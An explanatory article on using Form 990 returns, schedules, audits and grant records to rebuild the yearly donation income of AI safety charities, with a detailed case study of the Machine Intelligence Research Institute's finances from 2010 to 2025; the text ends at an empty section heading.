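# Reconstructing AI safety nonprofits' income from Form 990 filings and financial reports

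## What records show an AI safety nonprofit's income?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American charity concerned with the danger that artificial intelligence smarter than people would pose. Between 2022 and 2025, its best-known researchers published four pieces arguing that such AI, if anyone builds it soon, will very probably kill everyone. These publications may have increased donations by frightening readers, or reduced them because MIRI's own leaders describe the cause as close to lost. US charities have to publish their tax returns, so an outsider can roughly test both possibilities.

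Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. For about two decades the institute mostly did technical research on how to build superhuman AI without a catastrophe. Around 2022 it turned to warning about the danger, as MIRI (2025) told prospective donors. MIRI is fairly small, with 28 employees over the year and about $6.5 million in spending, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

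The four pessimistic publications are these:

- "Death with Dignity" (April 2022). Yudkowsky posted this essay around April Fools' Day, though its argument was serious: humanity will almost certainly fail to control superhuman AI in time, and people should work to improve the slim odds anyway, as the more dignified way to lose.
- "AGI Ruin" (June 2022). Yudkowsky lists reasons why artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would kill everyone by default, and why the existing safety proposals would not stop it.
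- The TIME op-ed (March 2023). Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest AI models, and wants governments to be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In this book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would end human life, whoever builds it.

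None of the four publications is a fundraising appeal. The book was sold, but MIRI told donors that it had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, and that sales would bring the institute no net income. If the publications helped MIRI's finances, they must have done so mainly by attracting donations.

### The tax return

Form 990 is the yearly information return that most US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The completed form is public, except for certain details about contributors, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

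Charities break down their revenue in Part VIII of Form 990. Line 1h is total contributions, meaning gifts and grants. Line 12 is total revenue, which also includes investment income, sales and any other income. Total revenue is easy to mistake for contributions, and the error can be large. In 2024, MIRI's investment income, gains on assets it sold, book sales and fees from sharing its office together exceeded its contributions.

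Line 1h of Form 990 gives one total for twelve months of contributions, so a return doesn't show when a gift was made. "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" both came out in the first half of 2022, so any donations they prompted are included in the same total as donations made that January, before either was published. The 2025 total has the same problem, since the book came out with only three and a half months left in the year.

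Small groups don't file the full form at all. The IRS sorts organizations by gross receipts, meaning everything that came in before subtracting any costs, and by total assets:

| Organization | Form it files |
|---|---|
| Gross receipts normally $50,000 or less | 990-N, a brief electronic notice |
| Gross receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 | 990-EZ, a short return |
| Gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or assets of $500,000 or more | 990 |
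| Private foundation of any size | 990-PF |

These are minimum requirements, and a small charity may choose to file a longer form. One that files only the 990-N leaves no useful income history, so an AI safety group's income in its first years is often missing from the record.

### The schedules

Several attachments to the form, called schedules, help to explain a year's total.

A charity uses Schedule A to show the IRS that it has broad public support, usually by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. It may leave out "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts that would distort the result. An outsider can detect the omission by comparing a year's figure on a later Schedule A with the return for that year. MIRI's 2024 return lists $5.3 million in contributions for 2021 on Schedule A. Its 2021 return lists $25.8 million, according to *Machine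 Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity filings.

Schedule A also has a line that measures how much a charity relies on large donors. The charity adds up the amounts by which each private donor's giving over the five years exceeded 2% of total support. MIRI's total was about $4.4 million for 2020 to 2024, excluding unusual grants. Some donors therefore gave large amounts, but the schedule doesn't show how many there were or in which years they gave.

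Schedule D reconciles the revenue in a charity's audited accounts with the revenue on its return. For 2024, MIRI's revenue was $2,065,433 in its audited accounts but $1,534,913 on its return, mainly because the audited accounts included gains on investments that MIRI still held.

Schedule M covers gifts of property. IRS rules require a charity to attach it when its noncash gifts for the year exceed $25,000. US tax law treats cryptocurrency as property, so a large gift of bitcoin or ether should appear there unless the donor sells the coins first and gives the dollars. MIRI's 2024 return has no Schedule M, which is consistent with the $9,998 of noncash gifts on its revenue page.

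### What the public can't see on Schedule B

Schedule B would answer most questions about large donors if everyone could read it. A charity uses it to list the name, address and amount given for each person or organization that gave $5,000 or more during the year. A charity that passes the one-third support test may use a higher threshold, 2% of the year's contributions, whenever that exceeds $5,000. The 2% threshold is $12,000 in a year with $600,000 of contributions and $500,000 in a year with $25 million. In the latter year, a donor of $400,000 would not appear even on the confidential copy.

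The IRS must remove donors' identities before it releases a charity's return, and the charity may remove them from the copies it hands out, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin's *Exempt Organizations Can Redact Donor Identifying Information from IRS Form 990* (2015). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the size of each gift and the description of any donated property are open to inspection unless they would clearly identify the donor. In practice, though, public copies tend to omit Schedule B entirely. Adler & Colvin note that copies from GuideStar, another database of charity filings, come without it, and the copy of the 2024 return on MIRI's website also lacks it.

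A charity may write "anonymous" on Schedule B only when it doesn't know who gave. MIRI and the IRS may therefore both know who a donor is even if MIRI's website calls that donor anonymous. Organizations other than charities and political committees, including the "social welfare" groups that do much of Washington's lobbying, must still keep their donors' names on file but no longer have to give them to the IRS.

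Donor secrecy is a limited obstacle here, because checking whether a $5 million gift followed an essay requires the gift's date and size, and a charity can disclose both without naming the donor.

### Funders' records

The giver's own filing often records the same gift. A private foundation, typically a charity funded by one person, family or company, files Form 990-PF, which lists the recipients and amounts of the grants it paid during the year. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* says that private foundations are excepted from the rule that shields other charities' contributors, so a reader can also see who funded the foundation. A public charity that makes grants files the ordinary Form 990 and reports the recipients of more than $5,000 on another attachment, Schedule I.

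Some grantmakers also publish lists of their grants. Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has a grants database. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is associated with the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, publishes the results of its funding rounds. These lists date grants much more precisely than a tax return does, and sometimes give the reasons for them. But the date is usually when the grant was decided, and the money may arrive months later or in instalments, so the recipient may record it in a different year.

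Individuals who give their own money file no public record of it, so outsiders depend on what the charity chooses to publish. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, with $5.4 million. The list covers donors of $5,000 or more who agreed to appear. It gives each donor's lifetime total without splitting it by year, and it includes the matching funds that recent donors' gifts attracted, so adding up the entries could count some dollars twice. Comparing archived copies of the page from different dates would show roughly when some of the gifts were made.

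### Audits and fundraiser posts

Audited statements cover the same money as the return under somewhat different accounting rules. They are useful mainly for their notes, which may explain that a donor has restricted a gift to later years or that one source supplied a large share of the year's income. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has an accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and a full audit for each year from 2016 to 2025. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for oddities, whereas an auditor tests the records. Other groups disclose less, and no central collection supplies the missing audits. ProPublica links to audits only for nonprofits that spent at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year, which few AI safety charities are likely to do.

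Fundraiser posts come out sooner than other records but are the least checked. They show when an organization asked for money, often to the day. The date matters because donations that arrive after a charity publishes a famous book and then runs an appeal could be due to either. The posts also contain plans and forecasts that tax returns don't, such as MIRI's estimate in late 2025 that it would end the year with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more.

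Readers sometimes have to work out what a headline total includes. MIRI reported that its appeal at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million and secured all of a matching grant, under which SFF had promised a dollar for each of the first $1.6 million that other donors gave. The $1.8 million can't include the match, because other donors had to give $1.6 million to secure all of it, and adding SFF's share makes $3.2 million.

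### Deadlines and delays

A charity must file Form 990 by the 15th day of the fifth month after its tax year ends, and can get six more months by asking, according to Tax990's *What IRS Form 990 do I file*, a help page from a seller of filing software. For a calendar tax year, the deadline is 15 May, or 15 November with the extension. MIRI's chief financial officer signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, close to the extended deadline, so a donation made to MIRI in January 2024 could not appear in a filing until about 22 months later.

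A nonprofit's tax year may not match the calendar year. Each Form 990 is labeled with the year in which its accounting period began, so one charity's 2025 return may run to June 2026 while another's ends in December 2025. Anyone comparing several organizations' returns with a dated event has to check the period printed at the top of each one.

After a charity files its return, the IRS has to process and post it, which it has not always done promptly. Andrea Suozzo of ProPublica reported the end of a yearslong delay, after which the news organization could add more than 900,000 recently released filings to its database. The Aspen Institute's *IRS Comments 2025 Form 990 Series* (2025) criticized an outage of about a month on the agency's download page that year. A return missing from the databases may therefore still be waiting to be posted. It may be on the charity's own website, or the charity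 can be asked for it, since it has a legal duty to make its returns available. State regulators may also have a copy. MIRI's return lists California, Georgia and Massachusetts as states that require one.

### Where the files are

Machine-readable returns go back to about 2011. In June 2016 the IRS released 1.4 million electronically filed returns from 2011 onward for free, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *IRS opens up Form 990 data* (2016). The collection was first hosted on Amazon's servers, but at the end of 2021 the IRS stopped updating that copy and made its own search site the only official source for new files (IRS, 2021). The agency now updates the data monthly and offers the returns in batches by year and month.

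Finding one charity in these batches is tedious. The Aspen Institute objects that users must download the full series, which it puts at more than a terabyte, to locate particular returns. For comparing many charities, the National Bureau of Economic Research's *IRS Form 990 Data* is easier to use because it has yearly extracts of selected figures, starting in 2012.

ProPublica is the easiest place to start when studying a single organization. Its page on MIRI has figures for every year from 2010 to 2024 and copies of the returns back to 2001, though someone would have to type out the earlier figures by hand. ProPublica leaves out the electronic notices that the smallest groups submit. It may also miss amended returns, so if a year has two download links, it is worth opening both.

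### Groups that file no return of their own

Legal entities file Form 990, but much AI safety work happens in groups that aren't separate legal entities. The IRS identifies each organization by an employer identification number and, with a few exceptions, does not let one organization report the finances of another with a different number. A project housed inside another charity usually has no number of its own, and the host reports gifts to the project as part of its own total. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit only in late 2023. To find out what the team received before then, an outsider has to look for grants that a funder listed under the project's name.

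The income of university centres is even harder to trace. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is part of the University of California, Berkeley, and state institutions of that kind don't have to file Form 990. Private universities generally do, but a few million dollars for an AI centre would be hard to identify in totals that include tuition and hospital income. Companies don't file Form 990, even if they do safety research, but a charity that wholly owns a limited liability company will often report the company's income as its own.

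Foreign charities answer mostly to regulators in their home countries. A foreign charity does not have to file a Form 990 if it normally receives $50,000 or less a year from US sources and has no significant activity in the United States other than investing. Donations from its American supporters may still appear in US filings, because many of them give through a US charity that passes the money on and must report the grants.

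## How do you turn the filings into a yearly income series?

Copying line 1h from each of MIRI's returns takes a few minutes and gives a usable first draft of its income history. Most of the remaining work is checking. A return may belong to a different legal entity, a total may disagree with the audit for reasons that have nothing to do with donors, and a gift may appear years before the charity could spend it. These steps work for any charity that files the full Form 990:

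1. Fix the organization by its tax number. Names change more often than employer identification numbers do. A search for MIRI's number, 58-2565917, also brings up the returns it filed as the Singularity Institute. A recently issued number can mean that earlier income is on somebody else's return. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, incorporated in October 2022. For most of that year it was a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, so a search for FAR.AI's own number will miss most of its first year.

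2. Take contributions (Part VIII, line 1h) and leave total revenue aside. MIRI's total revenue fell by 35% between 2013 and 2014, but its contributions fell by only 7%, going by the figures on ProPublica. Most of the difference came from assets that MIRI sold at a gain of $365,806 in 2013 and a loss of $129,329 in 2014. Fundraising costs don't distort line 1h, because charities have to report contributions before subtracting them. The IRS can fine a charity that reports the net figure.

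3. Reconcile the return with the audit. A charity with its own audited accounts has to do this itself, in Parts XI and XII of Schedule D, under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule D (Form 990)* (2024). An outsider can check the charity's version or rebuild it from the audit.

4. Separate individuals' gifts from grants. Form 990 has a line for government grants, but it puts individuals' gifts and private funders' grants together on line 1f. Some audits split them.

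5. Correct for timing. For each large gift, write down the year in which it counted as income and the years in which the charity could spend it. If they differ, keep two series.

6. Adjust for inflation. Multiply each figure by the consumer price index for the year whose dollars you want, then divide by the index for the year of the gift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for urban consumers averaged 245.1 in 2017 and 313.7 in 2024, so the $5.85 million that MIRI received in 2017 was worth about $7.48 million in 2024 dollars. Over a short period the adjustment hardly matters. MIRI's contributions fell by 63% between 2022 and 2024 before adjusting for inflation, and by 65% after.

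7. Check for amended returns. An amended return has a tick in the "Amended return" box on its first page, and the charity must describe the changes on Schedule O. It has to be a complete return, so its figures can replace the original's throughout. Since databases sometimes miss these, it helps to compare each return with the "prior year" column on the next one. The 2023 column in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, matches the 2023 return to the dollar. Schedule A offers another check, and there the figure for 2022 is $5,052 lower than on the 2022 return, a gap too small to matter here.

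Steps 3 to 5 need the most judgment, and MIRI's accounts contain a good example of each.

### The 2022 reconciliation

MIRI's total revenue for 2022 was −$490,936 in its audit but $1,906,891 in its Form 990. Someone who saw only the audit might think that donations had collapsed in the year "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" came out.

Two adjustments remove almost all of the difference. The audited figures come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* for 2023, which repeats the 2022 results for comparison.

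| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the 2022 audit | −$490,936 |
| Add back the unrealized loss on investments | +$2,430,345 |
| Remove donated office space | −$32,530 |
| Expected total revenue on the return | $1,906,879 |
| Actual total revenue on the return | $1,906,891 |
| Remaining difference | $12 |

The unrealized loss is a fall in the market value of investments that MIRI still owned. Accounting rules treat the fall as negative revenue immediately. On Form 990, investment gains and losses enter total revenue only when the charity sells the investments. Changes in the value of investments it still holds go on a separate line in Part XI.

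MIRI's free use of the office space was a kind of donation, and the auditors counted its rental value as both income and an expense. Wegner CPAs' *IRS Form 990 and Financial Statements* explains that Form 990 excludes donated services and facilities. MIRI's expense figures confirm this. Subtracting $32,530 from its audited expenses of $5,361,805 gives $5,329,275, the figure on the return.

The last $12 of the difference between the audit and the return is in asset sales, so it doesn't affect contributions. In the audit, MIRI gained $5,213 on cryptocurrency it sold and lost $1,042 on equipment, for a net gain of $4,171. The net gain on the return is $4,183.

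The same method works for 2023. Subtracting an unrealized gain of $910,574 and office space worth $224,584 from audited revenue of $2,998,202 gives $1,863,044, the figure on the return.

MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024 put 2023 revenue at $2,974,646, which is $23,556 lower than in the 2023 audit, because the newer accounts subtract investment fees from investment income. The return lists those fees as expenses, so anyone reconciling the newer accounts with it has to add them back. For 2024, starting with audited revenue of $2,065,433, subtracting the unrealized gain of $558,102 and adding back fees of $27,580 gives $1,534,911, within $2 of the return.

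Other charities' gaps will often close the same way. When the IRS redesigned Schedule D for the 2008 tax year, it added lines for the most common differences: unrealized gains and losses, donated services, investment expenses and corrections to earlier years. A gap that remains after those adjustments is worth investigating, particularly if it is in contributions.

### Splitting gifts from grants

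MIRI's audits have one line called "contributions" and another called "grants and contracts". Together they should equal line 1h of Form 990, which covers both:

| Year | Audit: contributions | Audit: grants and contracts | Sum | Form 990, line 1h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $662,330 | $936,227 | $1,598,557 | $1,598,557 |
| 2023 | $278,992 | $922,000 | $1,200,992 | $1,200,992 |
| 2024 | $173,568 | $422,338 | $595,906 | $595,907 |

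The one-dollar difference in 2024 is probably rounding. "Grants and contracts" could have included payments for work that MIRI did for clients, which would belong elsewhere on the return, but since the figures match, it evidently didn't in these years.

The match also lets you estimate line 1h for years whose returns are not yet in the databases. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed in July 2026, list $1,471,502 of contributions and $818,454 of grants, so line 1h for 2025 should be about $2,289,956. This sum excludes book sales, which the accounts list on a separate line.

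The audit uses "contributions" for only part of what Form 990 means by the word. The audit's narrower line is the closest thing to a record of individuals' gifts, but the accounts don't define it. A wealthy person can give through a foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants), and MIRI may or may not include either kind of gift on this line.

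Splitting contributions by source, even roughly, can change how you interpret a bad year. The contributions MIRI reported on Form 990 fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2023. Grants were almost flat, and 96% of the fall was on the line that includes individuals' gifts.

The audits also show how much of the money funders restricted, which in 2023 was $921,000 of the $922,000 in grants. Apart from money reserved for later years, the only restricted funds left that December were $416,870 for AI Impacts, a project inside MIRI that studies how AI may develop, and $5,400 for retraining people to work on AI safety. Much of the year's grant money was therefore probably for AI Impacts, so it is weak evidence of how enthusiastic funders were about MIRI's own work.

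This matters for 2024, when contributions on Form 990 halved. Restricted grants fell from $921,000 in 2023 to $310,000 in 2024, while unrestricted gifts and grants rose slightly, from $279,992 to $285,906. An explanation of the decline based on MIRI's pessimism would have to account for why only restricted grants fell.

### When a gift counts as income

MIRI keeps its books on the accrual basis, so it records income when it becomes entitled to the money, sometimes well before the money arrives. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting standards for private organizations in the United States, issued the rules for gifts in 1993 as Statement 116. They are now in Topic 958 of its Accounting Standards Codification.

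Under these rules, a charity records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. Suppose a foundation promises $300,000 a year for three years and attaches no conditions. The charity records nearly all of the $900,000 in the first year. It holds back a small discount, because money due later is worth less today, and records that amount gradually as the payments come closer. The IRS tells charities that follow Topic 958 to treat such a grant the same way on Schedule A. On a chart, the charity's income would jump in the first year and then fall sharply, even though the foundation paid the same amount each year.

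A charity counts a conditional promise as income only as it meets the conditions. Under the FASB's 2018 update (ASU 2018-08), a gift is conditional if the charity has to clear some barrier and the donor can take the money back, or need not pay it, if the charity fails. A matching grant normally meets both criteria. SFF's offer to match donations to MIRI's appeal at the end of 2025 depended on other people giving, so under these rules MIRI would earn the match as their gifts came in. If donors give part of the required sum in December and the rest in January, the match belongs partly to each year, regardless of when the funder announces or pays it.

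A charity counts a time-restricted gift as income in full in the year it receives it, even if it can't spend the money until later. It keeps the gift in a balance called "net assets with donor restrictions" until the restriction ends, then moves it to the unrestricted balance. The audit shows this move as "net assets released from restrictions", with a plus sign in one column and a minus sign in the other, so it adds nothing to that year's total revenue.

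Not every charity follows this timing on its return. The IRS's draft *2008 Form 990 Core (Parts VIII through XI) Instructions* (2008) described Statement 116 as acceptable but not required for contributions. A charity that uses cash accounting may report a three-year grant in three parts, as the payments arrive. A spike at one charity and steady income at another may therefore reflect different accounting methods, which can be checked in Part XII, line 1 of each return.

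Many people give at the end of the year, and accrual accounting can also count their gifts as income before the money arrives. On 31 December 2025, donors and funders still owed MIRI $419,077, up from $58,359 a year earlier. If the full $419,077 was counted in 2025, it made up 18% of that year's contributions.

### Following one gift through the accounts

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, a cryptocurrency token. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, according to its post *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. Under the donor's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

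The whole gift counted as income in 2021 because MIRI received all the tokens at once and didn't have to achieve anything to keep them. The announcement describes the gift as $2.5 million a year for four years plus a larger sum in 2025, but this schedule reflects a time restriction rather than separate payments.

MIRI recorded the gift at a little more than the sale price. At the end of 2024, with only the final portion left, the time-restricted balance was $6,085,297. Adding back four yearly releases of $2.5 million gives an original value of $16,085,297. This value is inferred from later balances, but the inference is strong because adding Buterin's gift of $4,378,159, received the same year as this one, gives exactly the amount that MIRI left out of Schedule A.

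Here is how the gift moved through the accounts. The time-restricted balances for 2021 and 2022 are calculated from the later ones.

| Year | Counted as income | Became available to spend | Time-restricted balance, 31 December | All donor-restricted money, 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16,085,297 | $2,500,000 | $13,585,297 | – |
| 2022 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $11,085,297 | $11,580,012 |
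| 2023 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $8,585,297 | $9,007,567 |
| 2024 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $6,085,297 | $6,251,692 |
| 2025 | $0 | $6,085,297 | $0 | $195,310 |

The last column is larger because it includes money for particular purposes, such as AI Impacts. By the end of 2025, only this money remained: $192,911 for the Eisenstat Research Program and $2,399 for AI Impacts.

The shape of the series depends on whether you count money when a nonprofit receives it or when it can spend it. Counted when received, MIRI's contributions fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022, a drop of 94%. If you spread the MKR gift over the years in which MIRI could spend it, the totals are $12.2 million and $4.1 million, a drop of 66%. The drop is still steep, partly because Buterin's gift remains in 2021.

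The two series diverge again in 2025, and here the mistake would be easier to make. Contributions received that year were about $2.3 million. On the available-to-spend basis they were $8.4 million, up from $3.1 million in 2024, because the last $6.1 million of the MKR gift became available. In the audit, revenue without donor restrictions rose from $4.8 million to $10.6 million in 2025, the year *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. More than half of the 2025 figure came from a donor who had handed over the tokens four years earlier, before any of the pessimistic publications existed.

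Money received is therefore the right series for testing what prompted people to donate, while money available is better for judging how badly MIRI needed donations in a given year. But the donor's limit applied only to that one gift. MIRI had another $12.2 million in unrestricted funds at the end of 2022, so it could spend much more than $2.5 million a year, and did.

### Valuing gifts of cryptocurrency

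A charity records donated property at its value when the gift arrives. The 2008 IRS draft illustrates this rule with a donated car, and charities also apply it to cryptocurrency. The IRS allows any reasonable method of working out the value, according to its question-and-answer page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. If a coin's price moves by several percent in a day, one accountant might use the price at the hour of the transfer and another the day's average, and get noticeably different results.

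Price changes after a gift is received don't affect the contributions figure. MIRI recorded its MKR gift at $16,085,297, or about $5,360 a token, and sold the tokens for an average of about $5,196, or 3% less. The shortfall of $492,468 appears to account for almost all of the $495,133 net loss on asset sales in MIRI's 2021 return. Line 1h still includes the gift's full recorded value.

Remaining contributions are those left after subtracting the identified large gifts. Subtracting the sale price given in the announcement, $15,592,829, would overstate them because the return includes the higher value. The difference is nearly half a million dollars, which would inflate remaining contributions for 2021 by about 9%.

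Coins that a charity keeps are more complicated, because the accounting rule has changed. Until recently, charities normally classed cryptocurrency as an intangible asset, like a trademark. They recorded it at its value on the day of the gift, wrote it down if it lost value, and recorded a gain only when they sold it. MIRI owns about 980,000 lumens, the coin of the Stellar payment network, and valued them in its accounts at $126,085 at the end of both 2023 and 2024, regardless of the market price.

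In December 2023 the FASB issued ASU 2023-08, which requires organizations to carry most ordinary cryptocurrencies at market value and to record gains and losses every period, even if they sell nothing. The rule is mandatory for accounting years beginning after 15 December 2024, but organizations could adopt it sooner, so two charities may account for the same coin differently in their 2024 audits.

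MIRI adopted the update on 1 January 2025, which raised the book value of its cryptocurrency by $201,261. MIRI added that amount directly to its opening net assets, so it never appeared as revenue. Almost all of the increase must have come from the lumens, which would put their market value at about $327,000, well over twice their previous book value. Prices then fell, and the 2025 accounts show a loss of $131,810 on cryptocurrency.

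Neither amount is a contribution. New gifts of coins still count at their value when received, but since the change, the audit's total revenue also moves with the price of any coins a charity holds. This adds an item to the reconciliation in step 3. For 2025, $131,059 of MIRI's loss was on coins it hadn't sold, and rebuilding the return's total revenue means adding that back along with the usual adjustments for investments.

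The audits also help show how much cryptocurrency came in. The cash flow statement has a line for donated intangible assets, which for MIRI was $1,499 in 2022, $9,582 in 2023, $9,998 in 2024 and $118,510 in 2025. The 2024 gift was in Tether, a coin designed to stay at one dollar. These figures are best read as minimums, because they miss donors who sold their coins and gave the cash, even if a price rise made the gift possible.

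## What did MIRI receive each year, and how much came from a few donors?

MIRI received about $63.9 million in contributions from 2010 to 2025. Roughly 60% came from three donors: an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, Open Philanthropy and Vitalik Buterin. Two gifts in May 2021, one from the investor and one from Buterin, made up 32% of the total.

The yearly figures below are in millions of dollars. Contributions through 2024 come from line 1h of each return on ProPublica, whose series ends that year. The 2025 figure is the sum of gifts and grants in MIRI's audit.

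| Year | Contributions | Identified large gifts | Remaining contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.76 | – | 0.76 |
| 2011 | 0.66 | – | 0.66 |
| 2012 | 1.01 | – | 1.01 |
| 2013 | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |
| 2014 | 1.24 | – | 1.24 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | – | 1.58 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 4.4–4.9 | 0.9–1.5 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 1.25 | 4.27 |
| 2019 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.7–3.2 |
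| 2021 | 25.77 | 24.3–24.8 | 0.9–1.5 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | – | 1.60 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | – | 1.20 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| 2025 | 2.29 | – | 2.29 |

A dash means that public records don't tie any large gift to that year, though MIRI may have received one. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how Open Philanthropy divided its 2020 grant between two years and how much one anonymous donor gave in 2017.

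MIRI received an average of $4.0 million a year, but only the five years from 2017 to 2021 were above that average, and they account for 77% of the total. The median is about $1.6 million, almost exactly what MIRI received in 2022. That was far less than in 2021, but typical of MIRI's longer history. The 2024 figure of $595,907 is the lowest in the series, even before adjusting for inflation.

### Before 2010

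MIRI has posted returns for every year back to 2000. The Schedule A attached to the 2010 return has columns for 2006 to 2010, so a reader can use it instead of copying figures from the early scans one by one.

MIRI's early income was evidently small. It ended 2010 with net assets of $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it must have started the year with about $170,000, or roughly three months of spending. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, was an important early donor. He put up $100,000 to match other people's gifts in 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, which is not a strong source.

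### The largest donors

The list below combines dated announcements with the lifetime totals, matching funds included, on MIRI's donor page, last updated in April 2026.

| Donor | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous investor (the MKR donor) | 2017 or 2018 | about $1,010,000 |
| Anonymous investor (the MKR donor) | May 2021 | $16,085,297 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016 | $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |
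| Open Philanthropy | February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years |
| Vitalik Buterin | Before 2021, much of it in 2017 | about $1,033,000 |
| Vitalik Buterin | May 2021 | $4,378,159 |
| SFF | Up to April 2026 | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Up to April 2026 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | Before 2015 | $1,627,000 |
| A second anonymous investor | 2017 | roughly $1.1–1.6 million |
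| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Up to November 2021 | $1,101,000 |

Since 2010, the MKR donor has supplied about 27% of all contributions to MIRI, Open Philanthropy about 25% and Buterin about 8%. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors in its history, so the typical donor has had almost no effect on the yearly totals.

Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two people who fund Open Philanthropy, also gave MIRI $10 million directly in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

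### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy limited its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, to $500,000 because its staff had serious doubts, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). They thought MIRI's work had some value, but they weren't convinced that its approach to AI safety was better than others, and they found the technical quality of its research hard to judge. In 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years.

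For its 2019 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy switched to having a committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy added more money that November, and the same committee set the amount in 2020. A few people's opinions of MIRI therefore decided a large part of its income in these years.

The 2020 grant had two sources. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do much of their giving, provided $6,243,750 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). The other $1.46 million depended on a partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) later updated its announcement to note that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

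MIRI seems to have received the full amount anyway. In November 2021, its donor page credited Open Philanthropy with $14,758,050. The four grants in the table add up to $14,606,250, and Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which republishes grant records, lists another $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for a program to retrain programmers for AI safety work. Together these come to $14,756,250, which is $1,800 less than the total on the donor page. If Delo's share had never arrived and MIRI had left it out, the total on the page would have been $1.46 million lower.

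By April 2026 the total had risen by a further $1,167,093, which is harder to explain. The increase may be money for MIRI's AI Impacts project. Open Philanthropy has funded that project through MIRI, including a $50,000 grant in November 2020, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020). But the 2021 total doesn't seem to include that $50,000, so this explanation works only if MIRI later started counting such grants.

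### Which years did the grants fall in?

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant covered 2020 and 2021. This matters for interpreting MIRI's income in 2022, when Yudkowsky published the first two pessimistic essays. If much of MIRI's ordinary-looking income in 2021 came from this grant, its other donors may not have reduced their giving much afterwards.

MIRI (2020) said the new grant, plus about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, would average $4.38 million a year over 2020 and 2021. There are two natural ways to divide the money:

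- If the combined payments were equal in both years, Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million in each.
- If the new grant came in equal halves, Open Philanthropy gave $4.91 million in 2020 and $3.85 million in 2021.

MIRI must have counted some of the grant as income in 2021, because its total contributions in 2020 were $7,629,217, slightly less than the grant by itself. This rules out a third possibility, that MIRI counted the whole grant in 2020, as the accounting rules require for an unconditional promise.

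MIRI's treatment of the 2017 grant suggests that it counted these grants in yearly portions. If Open Philanthropy paid that grant at $1.25 million a year, it still had $2.5 million to pay at the end of 2017. But MIRI reported being owed only $425,927 in total at that date, according to data from its 2018 return on Siviq, a website that republishes figures from tax filings. Open Philanthropy probably didn't pay the full $3.75 million at once, because the other large gifts of 2017 account for all but about $2.7 million of that year's contributions. Counting the grant in yearly portions would also be consistent with the accounting rules if the later payments were conditional.

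The 2019 figure in the yearly table depends on the same assumption. It is the sum of the last $1.25 million of the 2017 grant and $1.59 million of the 2019 grant, which leaves $1.06 million of the 2019 grant for 2020.

MIRI expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy paid about $8.8 million over those two years, which was about 60% of the $14.5 million MIRI spent.

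### The anonymous investors and Buterin

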